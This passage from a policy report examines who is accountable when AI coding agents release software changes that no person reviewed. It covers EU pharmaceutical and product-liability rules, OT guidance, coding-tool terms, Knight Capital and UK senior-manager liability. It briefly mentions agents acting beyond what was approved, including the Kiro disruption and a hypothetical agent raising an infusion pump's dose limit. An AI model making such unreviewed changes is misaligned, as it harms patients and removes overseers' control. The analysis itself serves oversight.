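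The certificate doesn't guarantee that each update is safe. Jeep's faulty update appears to have installed normally and caused trouble later, while the vehicle was moving. A rule about failed installations would not have covered that fault, so the carmaker's tests would have had to find it.

### Language models in medicine manufacturing

The EU has drafted Annex 22 to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which medicine makers must follow. Under the 2025 draft, adaptive and probabilistic models, including large language models, should not be used in critical manufacturing applications, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency's page for a workshop on the annex. Mondaq's *EU consults on new GMP rules for AI in pharma manufacturing* reports that the draft allows them in less critical work if qualified staff check that the output is suitable.

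The exclusion may not remain in the final text. EMA (2026) received about 1,300 comments on the draft and was revising it in February. At the workshop in June and July, it asked experts whether guardrails could make generative AI acceptable, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits even with them. Scilife reports that the agency's inspectors aim to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, with no confirmed date for adoption. For now, the 2011 version of Annex 11, on computerised systems, still applies.

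The draft's testing requirements would also be hard to meet with a language model. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that the draft expects manufacturers to prove that the test data is independent of the training data. A company that uses someone else's language model usually can't prove this, because it doesn't know what data the model was trained on.

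The draft covers models used in the manufacturing process itself. Suppose an agent writes a program that rejects any vial below a certain weight. The finished program always gives the same result for a given weight, and the manufacturer can validate it under Annex 11 like any other software. The draft therefore doesn't seem to prohibit coding agents, although an inspector might disagree if an agent could change the program during production.

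Annex 11 also requires a person to certify batches for release. When a computer system handles batch release, it must allow only a Qualified Person, an expert who is legally responsible for the decision, to certify the batch, and it must record who did. A second agent can't take this role, however accurate it is.

### AI in industrial control systems

In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published non-binding guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumping water at a waterworks or opening a valve in a chemical plant.

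The agencies advise that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. They also recommend human oversight, and safeguards that let the AI fail without disrupting essential operations. They are concerned partly that models will give wrong answers and partly that operators will lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

Like the draft Annex 22, the guidance mainly covers AI in the running system. An operator could follow it and still use an agent to write control software, as long as fixed code made the safety decisions and engineers tested that code before installation. If the agent could also install its changes on a working plant without approval, it would in effect be deciding how the plant responds to danger, and the guidance should then apply to the agent too.

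### The rules compared

In the table, the second column is interpretation. The other columns summarise what the rules provide, except where they mention practice.

| Rule and status | May one change ship without a person? | What must be fixed beforehand | What must be recorded | Who must be named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, if people can oversee and stop the system effectively | Oversight measures and automatic logging | Logs, kept for at least six months | The people the deployer assigns to oversight |
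| DORA (applies now) | Possibly, if an independent function approved the class and controls the check | A change process that management has approved, with fallback procedures | Every change, with its tests and approval | The management body, which is ultimately responsible |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (applies now) | Possibly, if the company can prove that automated approval works | Internal controls, which in practice include separation of duties | Evidence for management's assessment | The chief executive and chief financial officer |
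| PCI DSS 4.0.1 (applies through contracts) | Possibly, if the review is automated and an authorised party approved the class | A change procedure and separate roles | Reason, security impact, tests and approval | The authorised party |
| FDA change plans (available now) | Without a new FDA review, yes, but probably not without a person at the manufacturer | The permitted changes, test method and pass criteria | Test results and the release decision | The person who authorises the release |
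| UN Regulation 156 (applies where adopted) | Yes, unless the update needs skilled work or a new approval | A certified update process | Versions, target vehicles, effects and test confirmation | The carmaker |
| Annex 22 (draft) and Annex 11 (applies now) | Possibly for validated code, but not for certifying a batch | Validation and a change procedure | Changes and the batch decision | The Qualified Person |
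| Operational-technology guidance (not binding) | It doesn't prohibit this, but unreviewed changes to safety functions would go against its advice | Oversight and a safe way for the AI to fail | No binding requirement | No individual |

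## Who answers when an automated change causes harm

If a software change that nobody read causes a patient's overdose, somebody has to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens calls the party that owes the explanation the actor, and the party that questions and judges it the forum. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum might be a court, a regulator or a professional body.

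An agent can be recorded as the author of a change but cannot fill the actor's role. GitHub's Copilot agent, for example, appears as the author of its code, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. But its explanations are weak evidence, and it has nothing to lose. Retraining or deleting it would be closer to repairing a tool than to penalising an employee.

Bovens considers possible consequences essential to accountability, because without them the actor is only supplying information. He also argues that transparency isn't enough, since publishing information doesn't mean any particular forum will examine it. Even a perfect audit trail therefore doesn't make anyone accountable unless some party has to answer for what it contains.

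### What the coding tools' terms require

Contracts usually give that role to the user. Farrag and Saber compared 121 documents, some of them duplicates, covering four coding tools and the policies of seven providers. They divided the work into nine events: assigning a task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening a pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. They then looked for five kinds of information about these events. For the approval of a change written by Copilot, the documents gave these answers in August 2026:

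| Question | Answer for Copilot |
|---|---|
| Who may approve? | Not the agent, and not the person who assigned the task |
| Who does approve? | A different person |
| Does anything force the check? | Yes, if the repository requires approvals |
| Who bears the consequences, as between user and provider? | The user |
| What record remains? | An entry showing that someone submitted a review |

The clearest mismatch was at Cursor, which makes the tool PocketOS used. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, but Cursor also sells the product that can approve changes below a set risk threshold. That product withholds approval if an AI reviewer reports a problem that needs a person, and Cursor warns that the product doesn't replace a full code review.

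Farrag and Saber accept that this is consistent under contract law, because a user can delegate a check and remain responsible for it. But it is difficult to prove later that anyone did the check. Cursor's automation may act under a shared team account, and none of the collected documents confirms that GitHub's log would mark that account as an AI agent. Across all four tools and nine events, Farrag and Saber found no documented record that the user had carried out the required check.

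They also point out that GitHub's audit log keeps review entries for only 180 days, so it can't help answer a question asked seven months after a merge. That probably overstates the problem, because the pull request normally still shows who approved it, and a company can save its own copy of the log. But neither would show what the approver had examined.

The finding depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched. Other readers refuted five of their eight original claims that something was missing from the documents. The finding about missing records is based on further readings of the same material, but the earlier mistakes are a reason for some caution. The documents also don't show what developers do in practice. On actual practice, Farrag and Saber cite Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Of those merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement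 by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction.

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, reviewed 14 policy documents for nine tools and found that providers generally gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. Some providers also limited their own liability. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid. Replit and Cursor required users to cover certain claims against the provider.

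Treude argues that this arrangement makes sense when a developer closely supervises an assistant, but less sense when an agent plans and carries out a long series of changes. The terms treat the agent's actions as the user's own, however little the user saw of them. A large manufacturer would usually have a commercial contract and might negotiate better terms, but some business terms are less explicit about the user's duties. GitHub's terms for individuals require them to review, test and validate output. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in three documents for GitHub's volume-licence customers, though other laws could still impose one.

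### Knight Capital's missed server

A firm can be responsible for a faulty release even if nobody there intended the fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a trading firm lost more than $460 million in 2012. AI agents played no part in the loss.

Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and didn't retest the feature.

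Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. Installing the code in stages did not expose it, probably because no customer orders used the setting until a new trading programme started on 1 August.

That morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping, because Power Peg could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led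 to more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

The SEC applied its market access rule to Knight. The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to limit the risks of their trading systems. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure.

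Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight was the only respondent. The SEC didn't have to decide whether the technician had been careless, or find someone who had chosen to send millions of unwanted orders. The rule also required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the controls complied. The chief executive didn't notice a drafting error in the certification and signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply instead. The SEC treated this as a violation by the firm.

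The same reasoning would apply if an agent had missed the eighth server, because the firm would still have lacked a second check and an automatic limit. But the case depended on a specific rule for brokers, and the penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss. Knight already had a strong financial reason to avoid such a failure. A pump manufacturer has a weaker one because the patient suffers most of the harm, so the law has to make the company pay for some of it.

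### Blame without control

Holding a firm liable doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that sometimes nobody does. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how the machine will behave, so the operator is responsible for how they use it. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible.

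A machine that keeps learning after it is sold can change its own rules. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer could have predicted this, so he concludes that neither can justly be held responsible for it, a situation he calls a responsibility gap.

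Matthias's argument applies only partly to a coding agent. The agent's model usually stays the same while it works, but its user still can't predict exactly what it will write. Matthias also rejects the remedy of having an expert verify every result, at least where the machine exists because experts are scarce. A company that uses agents because its developers can't keep up has a similar problem. But unlike with his lift, the company can use its delivery pipeline to test or block the agent's work before it affects anyone.

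People may also blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, which made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in an important tank, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a pipe that clogged that night. News reports still focused on human error.

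In a delivery pipeline, the person most likely to be blamed is a reviewer who had the authority to approve a change but no time to understand it. An engineer whose permissions an agent used is also likely to be blamed, as in the Kiro disruption, which Amazon attributed to user error. That engineer may have made a real mistake. Elish likewise accepts that the Three Mile Island operators contributed to the accident, but she objects to explaining it by their actions alone.

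### Answering for the decision to run the system

A company decides whether to use an agent, what permissions to give it and how much testing to require, even if it can't control each change the agent makes. It can also estimate how many incidents to expect and explain why it accepted that number, though it can't know which changes will cause them.

Matthias allows for something similar in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers. He treats this as separate from the lift's particular mistake. For a pump manufacturer, it may matter more than the particular mistake, because the decision to release dose software that no one has read comes before every overdose that results.

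Bovens uses the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contributed that an outsider can't tell who did what. A court can treat the organisation as the actor without first identifying the individual responsible. A court or other forum can also start with the most senior person, who answers to outsiders and then questions the staff. Bovens finds it morally better to judge people by what each of them did, since rank is a poor measure of guilt, but the forum often lacks the information to do this.

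The reply works better for explanations and compensation than for blame. If everyone at the company took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves punishment, as in many accidents that don't involve AI. A fine on the company also falls largely on its shareholders, and the managers who chose to run the agents may lose nothing. One solution is to decide in advance which managers will be answerable.

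### Named managers in UK finance

The United Kingdom assigns responsibilities to individual senior managers at financial firms. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to most other regulated financial firms. Senior managers need regulators' approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. At a large bank, one of them is responsible for internal operations and technology.

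Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a regulatory requirement, the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach occurred, and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove all three, but not that the manager caused the fault or knew about it.

In 2018, TSB Bank moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised the supplier responsible for the platform.

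Suppose a bank's agent releases an update that stops customers from making payments. The regulator could question the responsible manager about who had limited the agent's permissions, how the bank had tested the agent's work, and whether the reviewers had enough time. A promise of reliable results from the model's provider would be a poor defence. But one failed change wouldn't prove that the manager had acted unreasonably, particularly if the bank's controls were good and limited the damage.

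This reduces the risk of blaming the nearest engineer. But a manager who is formally responsible for technology and can't overrule the executives who want faster releases could also be blamed for harm they had little power to prevent.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability law is concerned first with the injured person. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must bring their national laws into line with it by 9 December 2026.

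The revised EU Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. According to *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), this includes AI systems and software that customers use as an online service. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

A claimant has to show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show that anyone was careless, so Matthias's gap does not prevent compensation. The court can consider whether the pump was as safe as the public could expect without deciding who could have predicted the agent's behaviour.

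Suppose a manufacturer sells a new pump in 2027 and later releases an update that no person has read. An agent has changed a dose limit from 5 to 50. A nurse then mistypes an infant's weight, the pump allows the dose, and the infant is injured. Several provisions would limit the manufacturer's defences:

| Possible defence | Why it would probably fail |
|---|---|
| The pump was safe when the hospital bought it | The manufacturer remains liable for defects in software updates under its control |
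| The nurse made a mistake | A third party's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient |
| Nobody could have predicted what the agent would write | The defence applies only if scientific and technical knowledge couldn't have revealed the defect, and a simple test would have revealed this one |
| The model provider's terms put the risk on someone else | A contract can't limit the patient's rights under the directive |

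The outcome of the case could also depend on the records. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It can presume the same where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, but this will be hard without good records of its tests and approvals. Claims are generally possible for ten years after the product goes on the market, so records kept for only 180 days would be of little use.

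Much of the harm from failed software isn't covered by the directive. It lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. Knight couldn't use it to claim for its trading losses, nor could PocketOS for its business data. A bank customer whose only harm was a payment missed because of an outage would also need another legal basis for a claim.

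Older products mostly stay under the previous rules, but Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. A small repair to a pump's dose check might not count as substantial, so a hospital could have pumps under both sets of rules for years.

### Operator, software maker and model provider

An injured patient can most easily pursue the pump manufacturer under the directive. The hospital that operates the pump isn't normally its manufacturer, but it could owe compensation under national negligence law. If the hospital used its own agent to modify the pump substantially without the manufacturer's consent, it could be liable as the manufacturer of the modified pump. An organisation that develops software for its own use, such as an ambulance service that builds its own dispatch system, also counts as a manufacturer.

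The model provider's liability depends on what the model does. If the pump sends its pressure readings to a model that decides whether a tube is blocked, the model may be a component of the pump or a related service. The patient could then claim the full amount from either the manufacturer or the model provider if the model caused the defect.

An agent that only wrote the pump's code is harder to classify. The code is in the pump, but the agent stays in the manufacturer's pipeline, so it doesn't seem to be a component. The patient could argue that the agent is itself a defective product, since it is also software. A court would then have to decide how safe the public can expect a coding tool to be when its provider tells users to check everything it writes.

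Once the manufacturer has compensated the patient, it may try to recover some of the money from the model provider. The terms of service matter again here, because the directive stops companies from limiting a patient's rights but leaves them considerable freedom to divide the cost among themselves.

| Source of responsibility | Operator, such as a hospital or bank | Software maker | Model provider |
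|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool's terms | Bound only if it uses the tool itself | Usually responsible for checking and using the output | Usually accepts little responsibility |
| UK senior managers regime | A bank's responsible manager may have to answer | Not covered, unless it is a regulated financial firm | Not covered, unless it is a regulated financial firm |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable if it counts as a manufacturer | Liable to people whom its defective product injures | Possibly liable if the model is a component, but uncertain if it only wrote code |

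A company that writes and runs its own software, as many banks do, is in both of the first two columns. A manufacturer that uses someone else's model is more exposed than the parties on either side of it, because it owes the patient compensation and may have little right to recover it from the provider. If it wants the provider to share that cost, it has to negotiate this before letting the agent release anything.
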